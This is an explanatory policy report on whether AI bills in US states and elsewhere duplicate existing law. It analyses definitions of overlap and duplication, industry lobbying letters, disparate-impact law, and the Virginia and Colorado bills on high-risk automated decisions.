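# The claim that AI bills duplicate existing law: how it is used and when it is true

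## What does it mean to say that an AI bill duplicates existing law?

Since 2023, legislators in US states, Congress, the European Union and the United Kingdom have debated many laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. A common objection is that such a law repeats what existing law does. Opponents may point to a discrimination statute, to a regulator that already supervises the industry, or to another government's rules that the same companies already obey. This report calls this argument the *duplication claim*. It is a claim about what two sets of rules require, so anyone can check it by reading both.

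In a typical case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, asked Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in February 2025 to veto House Bill 2094, which contained liability and impact-assessment requirements for AI. The Chamber argued that lawmakers should write new rules only where existing laws fall short. It wrote that existing laws "already cover many AI activities" and that ignoring them could lead to duplicative, conflicting or burdensome rules. It said the bill did not fit with one such law, the Virginia Human Rights Act. Youngkin vetoed the bill the next month.

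The Chamber complained that the General Assembly had never analysed whether Virginia law already covered the harms in the bill. It was more careful than people who make the argument in a single sentence, because it did not assert that the law covered them. The complaint is reasonable, but if nobody has compared the bill with the older law, nobody knows whether the bill duplicates it.

### Four claims under one name

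People who call an AI bill duplicative may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

People who say an AI bill duplicates existing law may mean that the harm it addresses is already unlawful. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks discrimination law whether a manager or software makes the decision. This version of the claim is usually the easiest to establish, but it often proves less than the people using it think, because many AI bills require somebody to look for the harm rather than forbidding it again.

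People who say an AI bill duplicates existing law may mean that a regulator already has the job. To judge that claim, one needs to know which companies the regulator can give orders to, what it can demand from them, and whether it has the staff and the will to do so. A statute that gives it a broad mission is not enough. A medical regulator's power to demand tests from the maker of a diagnostic tool, for example, does not give it power over the company that built the general-purpose model inside the tool.

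The claim may also mean that another jurisdiction already requires the same thing, so a second law would only add legal costs for a company that sells in both places. Whether this is true depends on whether the foreign rule binds the company and on who receives the information it requires. A safety report that a company files in Brussels does not reach an official in Sacramento unless someone sends it there.

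The narrowest version of the claim is that two regimes require the same file, test or inspection. A manufacturer of industrial machines with an AI safety component might have to document that component under both machinery rules and the EU's AI Act. This kind of complaint is much older than AI. Business Roundtable's *Overlapping Agency Jurisdiction*, a statement from an association of chief executives, describes the burden of overlap as repetitive inspections and data collection. This version can be true when the other three are false. When it is true, it is a weak reason for having no law, and the natural remedy is to merge the forms or add an *equivalence clause*, which treats compliance with one regime as compliance with another.

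In practice, speakers move between these claims. Within a page, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that existing law already applied, then raised a poor fit with a Virginia statute, then the cost to small businesses of a "patchwork" of state laws. All three objections could be sound, but proving one does not prove the others. The patchwork objection is nearly the opposite of the duplication objection, because a patchwork is a problem only when state laws differ.

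### Overlap, duplication, conflict and gap

A 2010 statute requires the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to report every year on federal programs with duplicative goals or activities, so GAO has had to define its terms precisely. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for reviewers, defines all three terms. Fragmentation exists when more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need and there is room to improve the service. Overlap exists when agencies or programs have similar goals, use similar activities to reach them, or serve similar beneficiaries. Duplication exists when they carry out the same activities, or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. Overlap and duplication therefore differ mainly in whether what the programs do is similar or the same.

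GAO accepts that a large or complex task may call for several agencies, so it does not treat overlap as a fault in itself, though it does regard overlap as a possible sign of duplication to come. Its four annual reports from 2011 to 2014 still listed 188 areas in which the government could reduce or better manage duplication and related issues, save money or raise revenue. GAO estimated that action on its suggestions had produced about $20 billion in benefits by 2014.

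GAO wrote for programs that hand out services, and a law that imposes duties has no beneficiaries in quite that sense. Carried over to rules, the terms need some adjusting:

- Two rules *overlap* when they reach some of the same people, conduct or harms without requiring the same things.
- *Duplication* means that two rules require the same thing of the same people for the same purpose, so that the second adds only cost.
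- Two rules *conflict* when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other.
- A *gap* is a harm or a kind of conduct that no existing rule reaches, or that a rule reaches only on paper because nobody can enforce it.

Regulation of a single field can have both overlaps and gaps. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give the example of American financial regulation, where five federal agencies each supervised part of the industry. Critics called the arrangement duplicative because one bank could answer to several agencies, and woefully inadequate because some nonbank financial firms answered to none. A bill aimed at the unsupervised firms would have sounded duplicative to a banker whom several agencies already supervised.

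### Why a legislature might want two rules

Most people use "overlap" as a criticism. The political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) is the best-known defence of overlap. It opens with a flight that developed a rudder problem, which the pilot compensated for by using other features of the aircraft to land. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system" and that this accounts for its reliability.

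If an airplane engine fails on one flight in a thousand, and a second engine fails just as often but for unrelated reasons, both fail on one flight in a million. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran 2011) describes how legal scholars apply this reasoning to government, where food stamps and the earned income tax credit both relieve poverty and one may still work if the other fails. The reasoning depends on the two being independent. A state attorney general and a federal agency are fairly independent, because a new president who halts federal enforcement does not halt the state's, but two statutes enforced by the same understaffed office are not independent at all.

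Freeman and Rossi reject the word "redundant" because it suggests literal duplication where there is usually none. Antitrust is the hardest case for their view, since the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law and one agency could presumably do it. But the department pursues criminal penalties and triple damages, while the commission tends to seek orders about future conduct and, unlike the department, is independent of the president. If even these two agencies do not truly duplicate each other, two bodies of law that happen to mention the same harm probably don't either.

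They also collect reasons why Congress might deliberately spread authority across agencies. Different agencies have different expertise, and an industry that wants to capture its regulator must lobby two agencies instead of one. One agency may also catch what another misses. They imagine an offshore oil regulator that fails to enforce its safety standards and a Coast Guard inspection that finds the fault anyway. Aagaard found that overlap between federal environmental and workplace-safety regulators let them smooth over breaks between statutes. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that Congress should have considered more overlap after the financial crisis, since a bank that can choose a single regulator can choose the weakest.

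Freeman and Rossi also list the drawbacks of overlap: agencies quarrel over jurisdiction, companies face inconsistent or repeated demands, and in extreme cases no agency acts. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in food safety, and when GAO reviewed that system in 2008, it found inconsistent oversight and poor coordination. A legislature that created an overlap may not have wanted one. Doran traces most overlap to congressional committees that guard and extend their own jurisdiction. Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, also finds that grants of the same power to two agencies are mostly unintended or incidental to something else.

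Marisam nevertheless argues that preventing duplicate grants of power in advance takes more resources than letting Congress and the White House sort them out afterwards and leaving some in place. This counts against requiring a legislature to remove every possible duplication before it acts. But sorting out duplication afterwards only partly works for AI bills, because the White House can tell two federal agencies to divide the work between them but has no such authority over California's regulators or the European Commission. A company that answers to all of them has to sort out the overlapping requirements itself.

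Much of this scholarship concerns agencies that share a power, whereas disputes over AI bills more often concern rules that share a subject. *Overlapping Legal Rules in Financial Regulation and the Administrative State* (Turk, 2020) is more relevant because it defines regulatory overlap as the use of several legal rules together against one market failure. It gives two examples from banking, which share a purpose but apply at different times. Capital requirements make a bank's collapse less likely by obliging it to fund itself partly with its owners' money. Resolution procedures govern what happens if a large bank collapses anyway.

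### Duties before harm and liability after it

Nearly every fight over AI legislation involves the same difference in timing. A *before-harm duty* is an obligation to test, document, report or hold back a product before it has hurt anyone. *After-harm liability* means having to pay or facing possible punishment once harm has happened. The standard example is negligence law, which requires someone who fails to take reasonable care and injures another person to compensate them. The possibility of having to pay may well make a company careful in advance, but negligence law does not normally require it to show its safety tests to an official before anyone is hurt.

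Whether a bill duplicates existing law also depends on whom each one binds. A *developer* builds an AI model or system, and a *deployer* uses it on other people. A software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a developer, and a hospital that uses the program to rank its applicants is a deployer. Older laws tend to bind whoever deals with the person harmed, which is usually the deployer. Some newer bills instead bind the developer of a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Several laws identify such models by the amount of computation used to train them.

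*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard economic account of when liability is enough. The answer depends on four things: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. When the company knows more about the risk, that favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Limited assets and unlikely lawsuits favour regulation.

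An invented case shows how much those last two can matter. A company has assets of $1 billion. Its product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A precaution that would remove the risk costs $20 million, so it is worth taking. But the company can lose at most its $1 billion. Suppose also that there is only an even chance that the victims can trace the harm and sue. The company's expected liability is then 1% of half of $1 billion, or $5 million. If the company considered only its liability, it would not spend $20 million on the precaution.

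A regulator could order the precaution, but it often doesn't know which one to order and may demand something costly and useless. For this reason, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) treats both instruments as imperfect and finds that using them together is generally better for society than using either alone.

Shavell's factors point in both directions for frontier AI. A large enough disaster would exceed any developer's assets, and victims might struggle to prove which model contributed to it, so liability alone would give developers too little reason to take care. But developers know far more about their models than officials do, which argues against detailed government instructions, though perhaps for making developers report what they know. His analysis shows that a duty in an AI bill is not a duplicate merely because negligence law already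 applies, though it does not settle whether any given bill is worth its cost.

### A six-question test

Judging a duplication claim requires comparing the bill with existing law, duty by duty. The six questions below are a working test written for this report, and no court or statute uses them as a set.

1. *Does the older rule reach the same people?* A duty on employers is not a duty on the firms that sell them software.
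2. *Does it reach the same harm?* A privacy statute may govern the data in a model and have no bearing on whether the model can help someone build a weapon.
3. *Does it apply at the same time, before or after harm?*
4. *Does it produce the same information for the same recipient?* A test result in a company's own files is of little use to a regulator who does not know it exists.
5. *Can and will someone enforce it?* "Can" is a matter of legal powers, staff and evidence. "Will" depends on who holds office, so the answer may change after an election.
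6. *Does obeying it satisfy the new rule?* In other words, would a company that fully complied with the older law have anything left to do?

A bill duplicates existing law if the answer to all six questions is yes. If the answers on people and harm are yes but a later answer is no, the bill overlaps with existing law, and the debate should be about whether the added duty is worth its cost. A no on people or harm points to a gap, at least for the people or harms the older rule leaves out. A no on enforcement also points to a gap, even if the older statute looks adequate on paper. Drafters can influence the answer to the last question. If the older rule already yields the same information but the company must file it again, an equivalence clause can turn that no into a yes and remove most of the waste.

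A long bill may duplicate existing law in one section and add new law in the next, so calling the whole bill either duplicative or new is often wrong. A bill that is wholly new can still be a bad idea. Vague definitions, high costs and a poor choice of regulator are all good objections to a bill, but they are separate from whether it duplicates existing law.

### A hiring tool that favours men

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 200 men and 200 women for a job. The tool selects 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

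American law already has a standard for judging that number. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection, as they stand in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 50% is 40%, so the tool would have had to select 80 women to meet the guideline, 20 more than it did. The shortfall alone does not settle whether the tool discriminates, because according to a heading of the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), a procedure with adverse impact "constitutes discrimination unless justified".

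The statute behind the guidelines is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination. It allows *disparate-impact* claims, which an applicant can win without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical document from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, explained how these existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. So an opponent of an AI bill who says that the law already covers biased hiring software is right.

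A state bill might require any employer that uses such a tool to calculate the ratio on trial data before using it, recalculate it every year, and send the results to a state agency. The bill would cover the same employer and the same harm as Title VII. But the first calculation would happen before anyone had applied, whereas a lawsuit follows a rejection. The results would also go to a state agency, which Title VII does not require.

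The last question shows most clearly that the bill creates a separate duty. An employer that selects men and women at identical rates, and has no other discrimination problem, complies with Title VII but still breaks the bill if it never calculates the ratio between those rates. Calculating and reporting a ratio of 0.6 would satisfy the bill, though an employer that did so could still lose a discrimination case.

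However, the bill would partly overlap with the guidelines. Their part headed "Information on impact" already covers records of impact and the evaluation of selection rates. An employer that follows it may hold most of the figures needed for the annual calculation, and a well-drafted bill would let the employer reuse them.

The remaining question is whether existing law is enforced, and the answer changed during 2026. In February the chair of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted and applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June that they were not, and that the guidelines rested on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The Justice Department said in its announcement that the guidelines had pressured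 employers into racial discrimination, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of its likely intent.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or end disparate-impact claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out. The EEOC plans to issue a final rule rescinding the guidelines and a proposed rule dropping related record-keeping requirements, according to *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy's review of the agency's agenda. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. An agenda is only a statement of intent, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) cautioned in July, and does not itself change the law.

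A woman the tool rejected can therefore still sue, but probably without the federal agency's help. She may never suspect that she has a case, because she does not know that the tool chose 100 men and 60 women. The imagined state bill would give those figures to a public agency that could act on them. This requirement adds more to existing law as federal enforcement weakens. If the EEOC also drops its record-keeping requirements, the bill will overlap less with federal rules.

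The Justice Department's reasoning does support the argument that an employer required to publish or report its ratio may start choosing people by sex or race to improve it. Supporters of such a bill would have to answer this argument. But it is an objection to measuring outcomes at all, so someone who makes it cannot easily also claim that existing law already requires the measurement.

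## Who makes this argument, and is it a tactic?

Trade associations and research institutes both claim that AI bills duplicate existing law, and some critics of AI companies partly agree. The claim can be a lobbying tactic and still be true, so who makes it doesn't determine whether a bill duplicates existing law. But knowing who makes it can help a legislator decide how much to check before relying on it.

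### One letter to three states

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) opposed Virginia's House Bill 2094 in a letter to the chair of a legislative subcommittee on 27 January, weeks before it asked for the veto. Richards (2025), a senior director of policy at the Chamber, wrote to a New Mexico committee about House Bill 60 on 30 January and to Nebraska about Legislative Bill 642 on 6 February.

The three letters follow the same order and use largely the same words. In each, the Chamber urges legislators not to pass the bill "as currently drafted" and calls the sponsor's goal laudable. It asks for more time to review how the bill's liability and impact-assessment provisions might conflict with state law. It says that, to its knowledge, nobody has done a comprehensive risk analysis to find where the state's laws already apply and where gaps exist. The next paragraph of every letter opens with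 the sentence "Existing laws and regulations already cover many AI activities." The Chamber then summarizes a March 2023 report by its own AI commission and mentions no state statute. After a passage on small businesses, it closes by asking for a thorough review of how the bill works with "the current Virginia statute", or the New Mexico or Nebraska one, but never identifies which statute it means.

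| Letter (2025) | State law named | Point absent from the other letters | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia subcommittee, 27 January | None | None | Do not pass as drafted; review first |
| New Mexico committee, 30 January | None | Individuals could sue under the bill | Do not pass as drafted; review first |
| Nebraska committee, 6 February | None | None | Do not pass as drafted; review first |
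| Virginia governor, 19 February | Human Rights Act; Consumer Data Protection Act | Poor fit with named Virginia laws | Veto |

Form letters are common in lobbying, and the bills were similar. By the Chamber's account, each dealt with high-risk uses of AI and included liability and impact assessments. But the three states have different statutes, so the letters should have differed most in the passage on existing law, where the Chamber changed little except the name of the state.

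In its veto letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce named two Virginia laws. It cited the Human Rights Act as a whole, without pointing to a section that required impact assessments. It mentioned the Consumer Data Protection Act only as an example of the small-business relief that the bill lacked.

The Chamber's principle of looking to existing law first and using new rules to fill the gaps is sensible. But somebody has to compare the bill with existing law, and the Chamber left that to the legislature while offering to help. Many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year, so a request for a thorough review can stop a bill without anyone voting against it.

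### What tobacco and alcohol companies argued

Researchers have studied older industries for longer, and their work shows what companies tend to mean when they call a new rule unnecessary. Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, reviewed research on tobacco lobbying between 1990 and 2013. Of 1,754 articles, 48 met their criteria, which included verifiable evidence for each claim. They sorted the industry's arguments into groups and counted an argument once for each policy companies used it against.

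Across 86 uses of these arguments, companies warned of unintended consequences 32 times, raised legal objections 30 times, called regulation redundant 13 times and disputed the evidence 11 times. Only four of the 13 redundancy arguments claimed that existing regulation was satisfactory or merely needed better enforcement. In the other nine, the industry pointed to its own voluntary codes or insisted that it did not market to minors.

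Alcohol companies used redundancy arguments far more than tobacco companies did. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* (Savell, Fooks and Gilmore, 2015) reviewed 17 papers in a similar way and found that 40 of 85 uses of arguments belonged to the redundancy group. Again, few of these (five) were about existing regulation. Praise for self-regulation was the most common, with 11 uses, and companies also argued that individuals should drink responsibly. The argument closest to the duplication claim therefore made up about 5% of the arguments in the tobacco review and 6% in the alcohol review. Both figures are rough because they depend on which lobbying fights researchers chose to study.

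Martino, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*, studied responses to an Australian health agency's review of alcohol marketing rules. Eight alcohol companies and associations discussed the review in their submissions, and all eight said that current self-regulation was satisfactory. The code they were defending was voluntary, and companies faced no legal penalty for breaking it. An industry can thus call a new law redundant even when there is little existing law, by citing its own code. Martino and colleagues suggest that the alcohol industry relied on the redundancy argument more than tobacco companies did because the law regulated alcohol less.

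The duplication claim is easier to check than that, because anyone can read the laws it refers to. The alcohol review also rated the industry's arguments against the evidence, and found strong evidence against the claim that existing regulation was satisfactory. Existing rules in Europe and the United States had not effectively limited young people's exposure to alcohol marketing. This finding doesn't show whether the proposed rules would have duplicated the old ones, since two rules can require the same thing and both fail.

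### Studies of AI lobbying

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have begun to sort the AI industry's arguments, but the main studies do not count the duplication claim separately. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, labels 100 news articles for signs that companies were bending regulation to their own interests. It reports 249 instances, and 49 of the articles contained an argument that served to justify such influence.

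The most common argument, found in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints of "red tape" appeared in 15%. This label covered descriptions of regulation as unnecessary, excessive or obsolete, so some of these complaints were probably about duplication. A further 7% of articles contained complaints about unclear or fragmented rules. Researchers had picked 25 of the articles because they concerned regulation and corporate influence. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage, and 11% of those contained complaints of red tape, which is probably the better guide to ordinary news. The study measured what one news agency reported, which may differ from what companies told legislators.

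Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied a far larger sample, the 10,068 comments that people and organisations sent to the White House about its AI Action Plan. They used a language model to sort the comments into six broad outlooks, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate", and read 45 responses closely, including the Chamber's. Industry generally favoured minimal regulation, though companies disagreed on much else. None of the six outlooks corresponds to the view that existing law is enough, so the sorting cannot show how many commenters held it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings with 21 witnesses, but its aim was to find broad themes in how people talked about AI.

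The Chamber repeats the claim almost word for word in its letters. These studies do not show what share of AI lobbying relies on it.

### The case in good faith

People who don't want to stop regulation can still have good reasons to worry about duplication. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research organisation, made the case in detail in comments to the White House in 2025. It argued that statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety already address most harms from AI, because they apply regardless of the technology used. It would rather the government enforce those statutes and gather evidence than write AI rules early.

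Part of its case is that a company selling hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California would have to track three sets of definitions. Colorado's law, as ICLE described it, covered systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision". New York City requires bias audits of automated employment decision tools, and California makes employers keep AI-related employment data for four years. All three governments are concerned with biased hiring, so a software company may reasonably feel that it is doing the same job three times. Strictly, the rules overlap without duplicating each other, and much of the cost comes from their differences.

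Small firms feel that cost most, because much of it is fixed. A $50,000 legal review, for example, would take 5% of annual revenue at a firm that takes in $1 million, and 0.005% at one that takes in $1 billion. ICLE also cites a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation that differing state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small ones. The estimate covers privacy laws, so it is a poor guide to the cost of any particular AI bill, but it suggests that inconsistent state rules can be very expensive.

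The Chamber's complaint that legislators don't compare their bills with existing law is also plausible. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in their 2025 sessions, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and drafters probably didn't check each one against existing law. Marisam's finding that Congress mostly duplicates powers by accident also supports the complaint.

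ICLE's strongest argument, I think many readers would agree, is about timing.

A legislature can write better rules once it knows which harms occur, and a premature rule may impose costs that nobody can recover. Congress set a precedent for waiting in the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred most safety regulation of commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred.

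The precedent supports relying on existing law less than it first appears to, because Congress wrote a new statute for the industry. Operators still needed launch licences, and they had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. These duties applied before any harm occurred, and some AI bills contain similar ones. A regulator that waits also learns little if nobody has to report what goes wrong, and waiting is a poor strategy for harms that cannot be undone.

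People who distrust AI companies also say that existing law applies to those companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a paper critical of the industry, argues that AI labs are, or should be, subject to the same laws on negligence, consumer protection and competition as other companies. But it treats this as a reason to use those laws, and also calls for new, targeted ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from new technology may make it easier for the industry to capture its regulators.

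### Telling analysis from tactics

An objector who has done the analysis can usually name the statute, and preferably the section, that already imposes the duty in the bill. A missing citation means more from some objectors than from others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Individual businesses rarely cited legal sources, while trade associations and coalitions cited them 3.33 times as often in comments of the same length. So a software company that names no statute is behaving like most businesses, but a national association that names none in three letters about existing law is leaving out something such groups often supply. Even when an objector cites a statute, it may not contain the duty.

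People who believe that existing law nearly covers a harm can also propose ways to cover the rest. ICLE asked for an audit of outdated federal rules and for guidance on how existing statutes apply to AI. IBM told the White House that any legislation should address gaps in existing laws on high-risk uses, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. In a 2025 letter to California, OpenAI proposed a kind of equivalence clause, asking the state to accept compliance with certain federal or European arrangements.

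But a proposed fix can be a tactic too. Savell and colleagues report that when Australia considered new cigarette warnings in 1991, tobacco companies decided to support the warnings then used in Europe. Those warnings were comparatively small and sat at the bottom of the pack. A legislator therefore has to compare the proposed fix's requirements with the bill's.

Support for enforcement is harder to fake, provided the enforcement targets the objector's own industry. One alcohol industry submission in Britain called for better use of "the panoply of powers available to the police and local authorities" against underage buyers, irresponsible retailers and people who misused alcohol, which would have left the producers' marketing alone. In its four letters, the Chamber never asks a state to enforce any existing law against AI systems. ICLE wants the Federal Trade Commission and the EEOC to keep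 policing harms, but the EEOC began to retreat from disparate-impact cases in 2025, which weakens that part of ICLE's answer. Anyone who still relies on the EEOC should be willing to argue for restoring that work.

ICLE also wants to loosen some of the existing law it relies on. It would change how the Food and Drug Administration approves medical software that keeps learning, and it doubts the value of requiring lenders to explain decisions made by opaque models. Both changes may be justified, but a legislator deciding whether existing law covers a harm should consider the law as it would be after those changes.

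A final clue is whether those making the argument keep the same position in other forums. In Europe, tobacco companies argued that public health was a matter for member states and beyond the EU's powers. In North America they argued both that regulation was "beyond federal jurisdiction" and that no single state could regulate national commerce. Each argument may have been sincere in its own dispute, but together the two North American arguments would leave no government able to act.

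For AI, the equivalent test comes when an opponent of state bills asks Congress for *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law on the same matter. If the opponent told the states that their consumer protection laws were sufficient, a consistent federal proposal would leave those laws in force. ICLE's proposal meets this test because it would override state rules on how companies design, develop, train and validate models, but let states enforce their general laws. A company's arguments in court can also be checked for consistency. If it tells legislators that negligence law covers its product, it should not later tell a judge otherwise.

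## Did discrimination and consumer law already cover the state bills on automated decisions?

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of Virginia, Colorado and California passed bills on software that helps decide who gets or loses a loan, a home or a job. Critics in each state pointed to existing civil rights, consumer or privacy law. That law did forbid some of the same harms, but it required little of what the Virginia and Colorado bills required, and more of what California's did.

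### Virginia's House Bill 2094

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (House Bill 2094, 2025) covered AI systems intended to make a "consequential decision" about a Virginian or to be a substantial factor in one. Such decisions included parole, schooling, housing, lending and access to employment. Andrews reports in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that the bill passed by two votes in the Senate and four in the House.

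Governor Youngkin's veto message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), cited "many laws currently in place that protect consumers" and listed their subjects as discriminatory practices, privacy, data use and libel, but named no statute. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of an association of conservative state legislators and businesses, had urged him to keep "relying on existing state consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws". The table compares the bill's main duties with the closest duties in older laws.

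| Duty in House Bill 2094 | Nearest older duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI | Civil rights laws forbid the discrimination itself, mainly by deployers | Overlap |
| Developers: document a system's limits and testing for deployers | No general equivalent | New |
| Deployers: run a risk-management program | No general equivalent | New |
| Deployers: assess the system before using it | Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act requires an assessment of risky profiling | Overlap, close to duplication for some large firms |
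| Tell people that they are dealing with AI and what it measures | Privacy notices describe the use of data in general terms | Mostly new |
| Give reasons for some adverse decisions | Federal law requires reasons from lenders | New in most other fields |
| Let people correct their data | Consumer Data Protection Act | Duplication where that act applies |
| Offer an appeal | No general equivalent | New |
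| Make some AI-generated media identifiable | Libel law lets people sue over false statements | New |

The assessment requirement is the best evidence for Youngkin's side, though neither he nor ALEC Action mentioned it. Since 2023, the Consumer Data Protection Act has required companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Virginians, and some smaller data sellers, to write assessments of certain kinds of profiling, including profiling with a reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact on consumers. The attorney general can demand to see these assessments. For a large retailer that offers credit, for example, this is close to what House Bill 2094 would have required.

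The bill's drafters had dealt with much of the possible duplication before the governor complained of it. The bill accepted any assessment made under another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". It presumed that systems following a recognised risk-management standard met the related requirements. It also exempted most insurers or deemed banks compliant if their own regulators already had suitable rules.

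Existing law covered less of the bill when the firm was smaller. Suppose a landlord with 300 flats buys a program that scores prospective tenants. Fair housing law forbids the landlord to turn people away because of race, with or without software. But the landlord is probably too small for the Consumer Data Protection Act to apply, and no civil rights statute requires the software company to explain what it tested. House Bill 2094 would have required the company to describe the program's known limits and the landlord to assess the program before scoring anyone. A rejected applicant could have learned the main reasons and appealed, at least if the program had used data from sources other than the applicant.

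On the six-question test, the bill mostly overlapped with older law. It deliberately addressed the same harm, defining algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Discrimination law already bound most deployers, though it applied less clearly to developers. For nearly everyone, older law did not already cover the bill's requirements on timing and information, so a landlord who had never discriminated would still have had a good deal to do to comply.

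ALEC Action conceded part of this in its letter. It asked for laws aimed at "proven and specific harms", which means acting after somebody is hurt, and it praised Utah for holding individuals responsible for their own conduct rather than holding the original developers of a language model responsible for it. Both are arguments against having the duties at all. ALEC Action also commended two Virginia statutes against sexual deepfakes, so it evidently accepted that new technology sometimes calls for new law.

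The bill itself had weaknesses. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, noted that the bill's definition of "consumer" excluded people acting in an employment context, even though its list of consequential decisions included access to employment. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and the penalty for a non-wilful violation was at most $1,000 plus costs. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that favours regulation, told Andrews it was pleased with the veto because the bill had too many loopholes.

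### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

How well existing law handles biased software depends heavily on the theory of disparate impact. A disparate-impact claim needs no proof of intent, unlike a claim of *disparate treatment*, in which an employer treats somebody worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991.

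In such a case, the applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory practice that would have worked as well.

The theory matters for AI because a program can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. *SB 947* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of Amazon, which trained a hiring system on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and abandoned it after finding that it excluded women. A woman rejected by such a system would struggle to prove that anyone meant to exclude her, but she could more easily prove a disparity if she could get the figures.

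In April 2025, a month after Youngkin's veto, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The text of Title VII had not changed, so an opponent of an AI bill could still accurately describe what it prohibited, but a job applicant could no longer expect the EEOC to investigate such a complaint.

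An EEOC investigator can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. Without that help, a rejected applicant must find a lawyer willing to take her case without those records, so the federal rule is now closer to leaving her unprotected.

House Bill 2094 would have filled that gap only partly. It gave individuals no right to sue, so enforcement would have depended on the state attorney general, and a future one could have lost interest, as the EEOC did. The word "unlawful" in the bill's definition of discrimination also tied it to older law. If courts accept the Justice Department's 2026 view that disparate-impact liability under Title VII is unconstitutional, an "unlawful impact" would have to be unlawful under some other statute, and the bill's duty of care would have covered less.

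### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, in May 2024. The law would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with risk-management programs, impact assessments and notices. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it. The association wrote that "a better approach" would be to strengthen the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, Fair Housing Act and Equal Pay for Equal Work Act.

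This argument is more candid than Youngkin's, because asking for stronger laws concedes that the current ones are inadequate. The letter did not explain what was missing from the three statutes or propose any wording. It did say that people cannot always pinpoint the source of an AI system's discriminatory outcome or determine who is responsible. If so, a victim who sues would have serious difficulty proving the case, and documents written before the system went into use would help.

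The result for the 2024 act is therefore much the same as for Virginia's bill. The act addressed a harm that civil rights law also covered and bound many of the same deployers, but it also bound developers and required work before anyone was hurt. An employer could have obeyed all three statutes named in the letter without writing an impact assessment.

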